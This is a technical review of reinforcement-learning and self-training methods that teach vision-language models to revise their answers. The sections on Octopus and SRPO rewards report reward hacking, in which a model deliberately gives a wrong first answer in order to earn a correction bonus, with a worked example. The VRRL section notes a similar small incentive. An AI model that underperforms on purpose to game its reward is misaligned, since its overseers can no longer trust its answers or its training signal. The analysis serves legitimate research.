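These scores can't support the claim that SRPO takes models past limits set in pretraining. They measure accuracy with one response per question, and Wan and colleagues don't report how many problems the original model could solve given repeated attempts. They also don't report the accuracy of first and second answers separately, so the scores don't show that reflection produced the gain.

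Part of the gain also came from the teacher. The version without the teacher is more relevant to whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities, but it was only slightly better than GRPO.

VL-Rethinker, which had no teacher, offers a rough check on how much SRPO's teacher matters. SRPO's 7-billion-parameter model averages 47.3 on the five benchmarks in the table above, only 0.7 points more than VL-Rethinker. The two teams used different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the teacher alone, but most of the improvement over the original model was evidently possible without one.

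### Building corrections from ordinary attempts

Rewards can only strengthen corrections that a model already makes. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how rare these corrections are. They added "Wait" to the finished responses of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that was right 79.8% of the time. Only 0.3% of all responses went from wrong to right, or about 1.5% of the wrong ones, and 0.2% went from right to wrong. When they added "Alternatively" instead, no wrong answer became right.

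Prompting with "Wait" had worked far better in Tsui's tests, but those used models without extended reasoning, and many of the errors had been inserted deliberately. A reasoning model has usually checked its work already. Prompting a model to correct itself during reinforcement learning didn't help much either. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the model corrected a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of its training responses.

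#### Pairing right and wrong attempts

The Octopus method creates corrections by recombining the model's own attempts. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each with a first answer, a marker that signals a correction, and a second answer. Any first answer can be paired with any second answer, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations.

Suppose the first and second answers are both right in six of the eight responses and both wrong in the other two. None of these responses corrects an error, but pairing each of the two wrong first answers with each of the six right second answers produces 12 examples that do. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight combinations, chosen so that half of the 16 end with a right answer and half with a wrong one. Among those that end with a right answer, it gives priority to those that start with a wrong one.

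The recombined text has to make sense, so the second answer must be a complete solution that doesn't depend on the first. To teach this format, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples. In each example, the first answer came from the model itself and the second from a larger Qwen3-VL model that had seen the correct answer. Training on examples written entirely by the smaller model made its outputs less varied, and it gained less from reinforcement learning. Octopus therefore relies on a teacher too, though fine-tuning alone added only 1.2 points to the model's average score.

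In a recombined example, the second answer was written after a different first answer, so it can't refer to the mistake in the one it now follows. The training therefore mainly rewards the model for solving the problem again correctly with a wrong solution in its context.

The trained model does sometimes correct its mistakes. When asked for how many years a line on a chart was above 4%, it correctly read the value for 2010 as 4.1% but wrote that this was not over 4. It then recounted, left out 2010 again, and answered five. After the correction marker, it went through the years once more, answered six, and wrote that it had missed 2010. Because only the comparison was wrong, a second look at the text could fix the error. In another example, the model corrected a perception error, withdrawing its claim that the 1-yard line was visible in a picture of a football field.

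### Wrong answers on purpose

Ding and colleagues also tested ordinary rewards without the recombined examples. When they rewarded only the second answer, the two answers stayed almost equally accurate throughout training, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. They then gave a higher reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one. After about 200 steps, the model began to give wrong first answers that it could then correct for the higher reward.

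In one response, the model has to find the length AB, given that AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5 and that AC is 25. It works out that AB is 10, checks the result and names option B as correct, but then gives D as its first answer. After the correction marker, it repeats the calculation, answers B and receives the maximum reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wang, Guo and colleagues saw the same failure before they developed AdaPO.

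#### How much a deliberate mistake earns

Ding and colleagues attribute this reward to Wan and colleagues, but it differs from the formula in the SRPO paper.

| First answer → second answer | Reward in the Octopus paper | Reward in the SRPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right → wrong | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

The whole difference comes from one term. If SRPO's accuracy reward of 0.5 goes to the second answer instead of the first, its totals become exactly those in the Octopus paper. That version simplifies to:

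reward = score of second answer − 0.25 × score of first answer

One version of the reward subtracts 0.25 for a correct first answer, whatever the model does next, while the published SRPO formula adds 0.25. A model that can already answer correctly therefore gets a higher reward for withholding the answer at first under the version that subtracts, and a lower reward under the published formula.

GRPO magnifies even a difference of 0.25 because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are right both times, and the other two give a wrong answer on purpose and then correct it. With the reward in the Octopus paper, the mean is 0.8125 and the standard deviation 0.108. The two responses with deliberate errors each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. Two right attempts and six wrong ones would get the same advantages under an ordinary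 right-or-wrong reward, so training would push the model away from answering correctly the first time as strongly as it normally pushes a model away from errors.

With the SRPO formula, the signs reverse, so the honest responses get +0.58 and the others −1.73. This discourages deliberate mistakes, but a genuine correction also gets −1.73 in such a group, because the reward is the same whether the initial error was real or deliberate. A correction gets a positive advantage only if its reward is above the group's average, for instance when most of the other responses stay wrong.

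#### Keeping credit away from the first answer

If the first answer earns no credit for the correction that follows it, the model has no incentive to get it wrong on purpose. SCoRe's bonus would otherwise make that incentive even stronger, since a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn a total of 11, including the bonus, while two right answers would earn 2. But Kumar and colleagues train each answer only on its own immediate reward, so a wrong first answer earns nothing from the bonus.

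In SCoRe and in Sherlock, an earlier method for vision-language models, the model gives its second answer in response to a separate prompt. In Octopus, the model writes both answers in a single response with a single reward, so the researchers have to solve the problem differently. In the first stage of training, they mask the first answer, leaving its tokens out of the loss. The model updates only on what it writes after the marker, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. In the second stage, they also train the first answer, but only in responses that are right both times or wrong both times, so a wrong first answer never gets credit for a later correction.

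Balancing right and wrong endings gives further protection against rewards that would otherwise favour deliberate mistakes. If half of the responses in a group end wrong, the average reward for the answers can't exceed 0.5. A response that is right both times earns 0.75, so it always gets a positive advantage.

### What Octopus gained

The next table compares training methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct by their average score across seven benchmarks of mathematical reasoning and general image understanding. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole responses rather than individual tokens, and Octopus builds on GSPO.

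| Training | 8 responses generated per question | 16 responses generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| SRPO, as reproduced by Ding and colleagues | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| GSPO | 66.6 | 70.7 |
| Octopus | 71.7 | – |

Octopus raised the untrained model's score from 62.2 to 71.7. It finished 1.0 point ahead of the best baseline, GSPO with 16 responses, and each training step took 28% less time. The lead is small. If each score is a simple percentage of correct answers, each average has a standard error of about half a point because the number of questions is limited. GSPO also was not fine-tuned on a larger model's answers.

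The advantage is much larger, at 5.1 points, when both methods generate eight responses. Tests of the separate parts suggest that most of it came from the recombined responses. Without them, Octopus scored 67.4, only 0.8 points more than GSPO, although it kept the teacher's examples and the rest of the training method. Adding random combinations raised the score to 68.6, and choosing them by the rules described above raised it to 71.7.

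Ding and colleagues conclude that the examples of successful correction caused the improvement. However, their selection rules also balance correct and incorrect final answers, which random combinations don't. Bay and Yearick showed that the GRPO update is largest when a group is split evenly between the two, so the model would learn more from a balanced group even if it contained no corrections. A fairer control would keep the balance but use only responses that were correct from the start for the correct half.

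Part of the gain may also come from training on more responses. GSPO improved by 4.1 points with 16 generated responses per question instead of eight. Octopus also trains on 16 but generates only eight of them, so it may be getting much of the same benefit with less computation.

There is some direct evidence that Octopus learned to revise. On MMStar, a test of general image understanding, its second answers were more accurate than its first, and forcing further rounds of correction raised accuracy again. On MathVista, its two answers together averaged about as many tokens as GSPO's single answer (1,063 and 1,041), so the improvement wasn't simply a matter of writing more. Octopus also did better than GSPO when each model had many attempts at a question, which bears on whether it gained new abilities.

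The improvement extended to text-only mathematics and general knowledge questions, even though all the reinforcement learning used images. Octopus therefore seems to have improved at reasoning in general, and its gains on image questions may not come from better perception or more careful checking of the image.

### Why SRPO lost to plain GRPO

Wan and colleagues found that SRPO scored 3.7 points above GRPO, but in Ding and colleagues' reproduction it scored 0.6 points below GRPO with eight responses and 0.8 below with 16. The studies used different models, data and benchmarks. The reproduction also seems to have tested only half of SRPO, because its training settings list a fine-tuning stage for Octopus but none for SRPO. If it did skip fine-tuning on the teacher's reflections, it left out the part of the method that contributed most of SRPO's lead in the original study.

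The reward may have differed too. Ding and colleagues say their baseline follows SRPO's reinforcement learning settings, but the reward they attribute to SRPO is the one that gives credit for deliberate mistakes. If they used it for the baseline, reward hacking could have lowered the baseline's score. The hacking they observed came from their version of the reward and doesn't show that the published SRPO formula would fail in the same way.

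If they used the published formula instead, the result fits Wan and colleagues' own figures better than it first appears, because without the teacher, SRPO's reward had beaten GRPO by only half a point outside physics. The newer Qwen3-VL model may also have had less room to improve, because its developers had already put it through distillation and reinforcement learning. Either way, there is little evidence that SRPO's reward alone improves a vision-language model more than plain GRPO does. A decisive test would run both stages of SRPO on the newer model with the published formula, and compare it with a copy that gets the same fine-tuning and then plain GRPO. It would report the accuracy of first and second answers for each.

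## Training experiments in which the model grades itself

Every method in the last section checked the model's final answers against an answer key. Removing the key is the most direct test of whether a model can learn from its own feedback. A model's grade of its own answer adds no new information about the right answer, but it could still steer the model towards the answers it prefers after a second look. Some methods that researchers call self-training or self-rewarding still use an answer key.

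### Self-rewards that depend on an answer key

*Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method called R3V. In each round, the model answers every training question three times, and the researchers sort its solutions by whether they reach the correct answer. They then fine-tune the model on three tasks: reproducing its right solutions, turning a wrong solution into a right one, and picking the right answer from three candidates. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote worked solutions to some of the questions to get the model started.

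After training on GPT-4o's solutions, Qwen-VL averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks. Rounds of fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised this to 59.3%, and R3V, which also uses the incorrect ones, reached 64.4%. The trained model was also better than a majority vote at choosing among three answers. In tests by Wu, Li and colleagues, models without such training usually did worse than a majority vote, so training with an answer key can evidently improve a model's judgment.

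A right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Cheng and colleagues read 100 solutions with right answers for each task and found that 8% to 70% were correct throughout, depending on the task. Many of the others misread the picture.

In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reward accurate perception separately. The model describes the picture, reasons and answers. The same model then answers the question again from the description alone, and a right answer earns a second reward, meant for the description. Suppose the question is how much taller one bar is than another, and the description mentions both bars but not their heights. The first answer may be right because the model can see the picture, but the second will probably be wrong, and the incomplete description will then earn no reward.

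The check misses errors that don't affect the answer. If the bars are 60 and 40 high and the description puts them at 50 and 30, the difference is still 20 and the description passes. The model also writes the description after reading the question, so it could put the answer in the description. And a good description can fail if the model makes an arithmetic error on the second attempt.

Both rewards compare the model's answers with the correct ones supplied in a training set of about 47,000 examples. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

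| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | With the description check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Ordinary answer rewards produced most of the improvement in the Qwen models, and the check added 1.5 to 3.5 points across the three models. That gain may not come from better descriptions, because the published formulas apply the second reward to the text of the second attempt, when the description is already part of the prompt. If the code follows these formulas, the second reward mostly trains the model to answer from text.

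Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly despite giving an inadequate description, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They report that the check lowered the average rate from 10.1% to 9.8% for the larger Qwen model, but the seven benchmark figures behind those averages have a mean of 8.7% both with and without the check.

### Sherlock: 20,000 labelled examples, then none

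*Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) begins by examining how the reasoning models VL-Rethinker and LLaVA-CoT, which had learned from worked solutions, fail to correct themselves. Another model inserted an error into the first half of their reasoning, and they continued from there. Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly what guessing would give. On the 1,000 questions of MathVista, VL-Rethinker wrote a word such as "wait" or "check" after the error only 94 times, and 64% of those responses reached the right answer. LLaVA-CoT did so 104 times, and 28% of those responses were right. Asking either model to revise a finished answer didn't help, even when other models supplied critiques.

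The researchers then trained the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision in three stages. For the first stage, they drew 20,000 worked solutions at random from LLaVA-CoT's training data. One copy of the model learned from half of them and then attempted the questions in the other half. A second copy learned to write the dataset's solutions to those questions, both from scratch and after reading the first copy's weaker attempts.

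In the second stage, the researchers created errors by cutting a worked solution at a random step, adding noise to the picture, and having the model write a new ending. This ending was likely to be worse because the picture was harder to see. The model learned to prefer the original ending, and to restore it when shown the worse one, without rewriting the steps before the cut. Training updates were more conservative when the cut was earlier and the noise was stronger.

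The third stage used no labels. In each of two rounds, the model answered 5,000 questions and revised each answer three times. If the three revisions agreed on the final answer, the last revision became the preferred response. For the rejected response, the researchers cut the model's first answer at a random step and had the model finish it from a noisy picture.

The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. For the last column, the model revised each answer three times.

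| Stage | Direct answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 58.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Preference training with labels | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| First unlabelled round | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Second unlabelled round | 64.1 | 65.4 |

The labelled stages account for 4.5 of the 5.4 points gained in direct answers. The first unlabelled round added 0.7 points to both direct and revised answers. The second added 0.2 to direct answers and 0.3 to revised ones, so the gains were shrinking, though two rounds are too few to show where they would stop. Revision raised the score by 1.2 points before the unlabelled rounds and by 1.3 after them, so those rounds mainly improved the direct answers. They did not improve direct answers on MathVista, where the score went from 52.2 to 52.0.

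The labelled stages taught the model to revise. A model fine-tuned on 20,000 solutions of the same kind, but without the correction task, scored 62.0 when answering directly and 61.8 after revision. Three rounds of revision also scored slightly higher than a majority vote over eight answers (65.4 against 65.1) and took half the time.

It is less clear how much of the gain in the unlabelled rounds came from the model's own judgment. Agreement among the revisions is weak evidence that they are right, because each revision builds on the one before. The noise also provided information that didn't depend on the model's judgment, since the researchers knew which response came from the clearer picture. The main experiments don't separate the effect of this information from that of the model's judgment.

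### How a shared error grows

The simplest way to train without labels is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. Suppose the true value of a point on a chart is 0.01. In eight attempts, the model reads it as 0.1 five times, 0.01 twice and 0.05 once. The table shows each attempt's GRPO advantage, calculated with the formula from the first section.

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the correct label | Advantage with the majority label |
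|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 0.01 (right) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The majority label reverses the lesson, making the common error more likely and the right answer less likely. At the next update, the error has an even larger majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived an upper limit on how far one update can raise the majority answer's share of attempts, p:

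new share = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

The multiplier m depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the current model. If m = 2 for each update, the wrong reading's share grows from 62.5% to 77%, 87% and then 93%, while the right reading's falls from 25% to below 5%.

Whether voting helps depends on how often the model's individual attempts are right. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time has an 85% chance of giving the right answer in more than half of ten attempts. If it is right only 30% of the time, the wrong answer has that 85% chance. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

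In *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with majority votes among its own answers as the only reward. Before training, its average score on four tests of visual mathematics was 49.5. Training on MMR1, a set of moderately difficult questions, raised the average to 53.2. Training instead on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions chosen because the model rarely answered them correctly, lowered it to 44.1.

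GRPO with correct labels also reached 53.2 on the MMR1 questions. The labels therefore didn't raise the average there, though they added 2 points on another dataset, Geometry3K. The MMR1 result fits the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, at least on questions it can usually answer. However, the two models could have learned different things even though their averages were equal.

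Longer training can undo the gains. He, Zuo and colleagues trained the text-only Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. At first this worked as well as training with correct labels, but later the model's answers became more uniform while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased its confidence in the answer it already favored, whether that answer was right or wrong.

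#### Why wrong labels often do little harm

The arithmetic above is too pessimistic because real training mixes many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied five text-only models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In a typical batch, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions accounted for the rest. Wrong labels therefore tend to cancel out unless they all push the model in the same direction.

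To test this, the researchers corrupted the labels in two ways and compared the resulting updates with the correct one, using a measure that is 1 when two updates point the same way. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left this measure at about 1. Flipping 20% by a single rule that marked long right answers wrong and short wrong answers right reduced it to 0.29. When the same rule flipped 31% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one (−0.13). The errors in majority votes behaved like the random flips.

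Training on majority labels sometimes corrected wrong majority answers. Before training, the majority answer from Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of them. Over the whole run, correct labels worked better than majority labels. They raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard mathematics test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority labels raised it to 77.2%.

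An error that most attempts at one question share may therefore be harmless in a large batch, but one that recurs across many questions is dangerous. Misread pictures could well recur this way, since an image encoder that blurs small differences would cause similar mistakes on many charts. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this with images.

### A frozen copy as the judge

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, tried to counter shared errors by adding a judge. The judge is a copy of the starting model, and its weights stay fixed during training. It scores each of eight attempts from 0 to 1, giving half the weight to the answer, 30% to the reasoning and 20% to the use of the picture. The reward, apart from a penalty for bad formatting, is:

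reward = share of attempts with the same answer × g(s)

g(s) = 1 + 0.2 × σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2 × σ(0.40 − s)

Here s is the judge's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers intended g to rank good minority answers above bad majority ones. But with their published settings, g ranges from 0.94 for the worst score to 1.03 for the best. In the chart example, the five wrong attempts each earn at least 0.625 × 0.94 = 0.59, and the two correct ones at most 0.25 × 1.03 = 0.26. With eight attempts, the judge can never put a rarer answer ahead of a more common one. It can only separate attempts whose answers are equally common, including those that give the same answer.

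The reported results are still better than those of voting. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on five visual reasoning tests, mostly mathematics, after training on three different sets of questions. Its average before training was 34.6%.

| Training questions | Majority vote | Vote share and judge | GRPO with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 35.4% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
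| GeoQA | 36.0% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| MMR1 | 36.1% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The largest gain, from 25.0% to 30.9% on MathVision, came from a version of the test with only 304 problems, so it represents about 18 more correct answers. In a separate comparison on two of the tests, rewarding vote share alone barely improved on the untrained model (22.9% against 22.7%), while adding the judge raised accuracy to 26.9%. This effect is surprisingly large, since the judge adjusts the reward by only a few percent. One possible explanation is that when all eight attempts agree, only the judge's scores distinguish them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify those small differences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the final version of the method replaces that division and scored even higher, at 27.6%.

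The judge's assessments contained information that the vote did not capture. On a sample of Geometry3K questions, the judge's top-ranked answer was right 40.2% of the time before training, while the most common answer was right 36.3% of the time. After training, the figures were 50.3% and 48.6%, so the judge's lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.7. The generation-verification gap shrank in a similar way in Song and colleagues' repeated self-training.

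Training did not collapse in 20 passes through the data. The model's answers became less varied, but they stayed more varied than with majority voting. The chance that at least one of ten answers was right fell from 57% to 54% on average over two tests, compared with 48% after majority voting and 53% after GRPO with labels. Wu, Shi and colleagues did not look for the point where gains would stop, but they name the judge's fixed ability as a limit.

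In one failure, the judge missed an error that most of the model's attempts shared. The problem has a tilted square inside a larger square with 9-foot sides, and the tilted square's corners divide each of those sides into lengths of 3 and 6 feet. The tilted square's area is 3² + 6² = 45 square feet, but the model took its side to be 6 feet and answered 36, both before and after training. The judge scored this mistake highly, so the reward reinforced it.

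### What still came from outside

None of these methods relied on the model alone, even where no answer key entered the reward.

| Method | What graded the answers | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|
| R3V | Correct answers | Worked solutions from GPT-4o in the main experiments |
| Vision-SR1 | Correct answers, for both attempts | Questions chosen from 24 datasets |
| Sherlock, unlabelled rounds | Agreement among three revisions | 20,000 worked solutions in earlier stages, and noise added to pictures |
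| Majority voting (Wei and colleagues) | The most common answer | Questions of suitable difficulty |
| Vote share and judge | The model's answers and a frozen copy's scores | Chosen questions and a scoring guide |

Ding and Zhang note that worked solutions like Sherlock's often come from powerful vision-language models, so Sherlock's labelled stages probably included some distillation. Choosing questions of suitable difficulty also requires knowing roughly how often the model is right, which normally takes an answer key.

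Human-written questions seem less important. Wei and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write its own questions from the pictures in three datasets and trained it on its majority answers. It scored between 52.2 and 52.7, compared with 51.2 to 53.2 when trained on the original questions. The pictures still came from datasets people assembled for teaching and testing visual mathematics.

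## Training experiments that show the model its mistake in an image

A frozen judge that looks at the same picture as the model can miss the same error, as happened with the tilted square. Some researchers therefore use a program that draws each attempt on the image, or carries it out, and returns the result to the model as a new picture. The yellow markers that helped GPT-4o find its transcription errors were feedback of this kind, though nobody had trained GPT-4o to use them.

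The program treats right and wrong attempts alike, so the new picture doesn't indicate whether the model made a mistake or what the right answer is. The model still has to work out both itself, and it can still change a right answer to a wrong one. But unlike in intrinsic self-correction, the picture gives the model image vectors that it can't get by rereading its own text.

### Guessing again after seeing the guess

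In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) introduced VRRL, a method that trains models to use pictures that show them their mistakes. They tested it on two tasks.

In the pointing task, the model has to find an item in a table or chart and give its pixel coordinates. The program returns a 200-by-200-pixel crop of the image with a red dot at the center marking the guess. The model can then guess again or submit its last guess, and it has at most eight turns. A guess counts as correct if it is within 40 pixels of the target or, on bar charts, inside the correct bar.

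In the navigation task, the model sees a grid with holes and obstacles and has to list the moves in the shortest safe path to a goal. The program draws the proposed path on the map as a red line.

The paper's opening example asks for the position of the value 11 in a table. Suppose the value is at (430, 250), counting pixels from the top left. The attempt might go like this:

1. The model guesses (340, 250), which is 90 pixels too far left. The crop covers the table from 240 to 440 pixels across, so the 11 appears near its right-hand edge.
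2. The model estimates the distance from the dot to the 11 and guesses (420, 250). In the new crop, the dot is on the number.
3. The model submits this guess, which is 10 pixels off and counts as right.

If the first guess had been 150 pixels off, the 11 would have been outside the crop, and the model would have had to work out the direction from the neighbouring cells.

### Practising recovery

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 pointing examples. Some contain a correct first guess, and others contain a wrong guess followed by a correction. The loss excludes the wrong guesses so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. The next stage uses GRPO, with three additions, on 6,000 examples.

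The first is random turn masking. Under ordinary GRPO, a bad first guess gets full credit if the model later corrects it. VRRL instead picks a turn at random and updates the model only on that turn and later ones. In a three-turn attempt, the first turn counts a third of the time, the second two-thirds of the time and the last always, so a bad first guess still gets some credit, but less.

The second is buffered roll-in, which restarts the model from its old failures because it makes fewer new mistakes to practise on as it improves. When an attempt ends with a wrong answer, VRRL deletes the decision to submit and stores the rest. Later, the model continues from that point in eight different ways, and GRPO compares the results. All eight continuations inherit the same bad guesses, so their rewards differ only because of what the model did next. About a third of the training examples start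 from this store. It holds up to 500 partial attempts, 30% of them correct so that the model also practises stopping.

The third is a reward for progress. A right final answer in the pointing task earns 1, and a wrong one earns partial credit if the guesses got closer to the target. For a guess d pixels away:

closeness = ½ × [exp(−d² ÷ 80²) + exp(−d² ÷ 200²)]

Moving a guess from 200 to 80 pixels away from the target raises its closeness from 0.18 to 0.61. If progress is the difference in closeness between the first and last guesses, the attempt earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.49. GRPO can therefore still learn from a group of eight misses, which it could not do with a right-or-wrong reward. When the researchers rewarded only the closeness of the final guess, the model improved its first guess and stopped revising. Gemini did much the same when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only its second answer.

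### How much the returned picture helped

Training for the pointing task used only small tables, and the model only had to find row and column headings. The researchers also ran four out-of-distribution tests, which differ from the training material in kind or difficulty. The tests covered larger tables, cells inside small tables, bar charts and scatter plots. Each had 1,000 questions. The table gives accuracy for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

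| Training | 3B, familiar tables | 3B, out-of-distribution average | 7B, familiar tables | 7B, out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one guess | 5.3% | 6.0% | 17.9% | 8.8% |
| None, with returned pictures | 5.6% | 4.5% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning, one guess | 80.4% | 24.5% | 83.6% | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning with returned pictures | 84.7% | 22.5% | 84.8% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, one guess | 96.2% | 30.1% | 99.6% | 70.2% |
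| GRPO with returned pictures | 99.6% | 40.0% | 99.6% | 73.2% |
| VRRL | 99.6% | 45.7% | 99.7% | 78.4% |

The pictures didn't improve the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests. It repeated its earlier guess in 77% of attempts on inner cells and 49% on large tables. Repetition wasn't the only problem, because on bar charts the model repeated itself in only 15.5% of attempts and its accuracy still didn't improve.

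Most of the larger model's improvement came from learning to point. GRPO with a single guess raised its score from 8.8% to 70.2%, and VRRL added 8.2 points. VRRL's advantage over single-guess GRPO varied by test: 18.4 points on bar charts, 9.0 on inner cells, and zero on large tables. The smaller model was much worse at pointing with one guess, and VRRL added 15.6 points.

These differences don't measure the value of the pictures alone, because training with pictures may also improve the first guess. One model also had a single guess, while the other had up to seven. Tang and colleagues didn't test the trained model with the red dot removed, or compare it with a model that makes several independent guesses and takes the middle one. They also chose which version of each model to test by its score on 200 separate large-table questions, so the large tables were not completely new.

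### Better first paths or better revisions

In the navigation experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on maps up to 5 squares wide and tested on maps 6 and 7 squares wide. They report how much revision added to accuracy, so subtracting that gain from the final score gives the accuracy of the first path.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first path | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, final path | Qwen3-VL-4B, first path | Qwen3-VL-4B, final path |
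|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one path | 29.0% | 29.0% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning with returned pictures | 23.1% | 25.9% | 29.8% | 40.8% |
| GRPO with returned pictures | 26.0% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| VRRL | 25.6% | 39.2% | 29.2% | 52.2% |

Qwen3-VL-4B's first paths were no better with VRRL than with fine-tuning alone. VRRL's entire 11.4-point lead came from revision, which added 23 points, compared with 11 after fine-tuning alone. The VRRL-trained model must have corrected at least 32% of its wrong first paths, and more if it also made some correct ones wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 10.8 of the 13.3 points that VRRL added came from revision.

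GPT-5.4 wrote the example corrections for the navigation task, so this training included some distillation. But the fine-tuned models learned from the same examples, so distillation can't explain why VRRL outperformed them. VRRL's lead came from practice with automatic rewards, and it is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can improve revision itself, at least when the model can see its mistake.

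Ordinary GRPO instead led both models to propose one path and submit it without revision, and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 4.8 points lower than before the reinforcement learning. A correct first path earned the same reward as a corrected one, and the first path was usually correct on the small training maps. Training therefore did little to encourage the models to keep revising, although they needed to on larger maps.

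The pictures can help even without training. On the small maps, they raised the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B from 8.4% to 34.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B barely changed (2.4% to 2.8%). On the larger maps, Qwen3-VL-4B rose only from 2.2% to 5.6%.

#### A small reward for starting wrong

The navigation reward has a weakness like the one Ding and colleagues found. It adds a bonus for successful revision and subtracts a small amount for each turn. Under the published formula and default settings, a path that is right the first time receives a reward of 1. A path that goes wrong at the first step and is then fully corrected receives 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 3 × 0.05 = 1.05, counting the final submission as a turn.

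Tang and colleagues say they used a smaller bonus for Qwen3-VL-4B to prevent reward hacking. That model's first paths on small maps became slightly more accurate under VRRL. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with the default settings. The accuracy of its first paths on small maps fell from 81.1% to 77.9%, while its gain from revision rose from 0.1 to 6.0 points. Mild reward hacking would produce this pattern, but the 3-point drop in accuracy, measured on 750 maps, could also be chance.

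### What each part of VRRL contributed

The researchers tested the three additions separately on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives average accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests.

| Training | Pointing | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with returned pictures | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| With random turn masking | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| With restarts from stored failures | 42.6% | 27.6% |
| With masking and restarts | 43.4% | 32.8% |
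| With the progress reward only | 42.7% | 30.8% |
| All three (VRRL) | 45.7% | 39.2% |

The full method, VRRL, had the best average on both tasks, but restarts alone did better on bar charts (43.9% against 33.5%) and on inner cells (26.1% against 20.3%).

The model trained with restarts alone nearly always submitted its first guess in the pointing task, so it made almost no use of the returned pictures during the test. Yet it scored 12.5 points more than single-guess GRPO and only 3.1 less than VRRL. Practising recovery had evidently improved its first guesses, just as examples of repeated reflection mainly improved first answers in Kang and colleagues' text-only experiments. VRRL's accuracy rises from one guess to the next, so revision contributes something in the pointing task too. But for the smaller model, much of the benefit of training with returned pictures may remain even if it gets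 none during the test.

All the trained models were from the Qwen family and had at most 7 billion parameters. The method also needs a program that can draw the answer. A point or a path is easy to draw, but many questions about photographs have answers that cannot be drawn.

### Undoing mistakes on a screen

A wrong guess in the pointing task leaves nothing to undo, but a model that operates a phone can open the wrong app or change the wrong setting, and then has to reverse that before it tries again. Its feedback is the next screenshot, which shows what the action did but not whether it was the right action.

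In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 to recover from such mistakes. In one example, the task is to create an event in Simple Calendar Pro, but the model opens Google Calendar. It detects the mistake from the next screenshot, goes back to the list of apps and picks the other calendar icon.

Ordinary training on screens made InternVL2.5-8B worse at noticing mistakes. The share of actions it recognised as having failed to achieve their purpose fell from 51.1% to 21.6%. When the researchers added exercises in checking and undoing actions, that share rose to 93.5%. The model picked the right way to undo an action on 48.3% of questions before training, 40.7% after ordinary training, and 93.8% with the exercises added. The exercises and the tests drew on the same two collections of phone tasks, so the model may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

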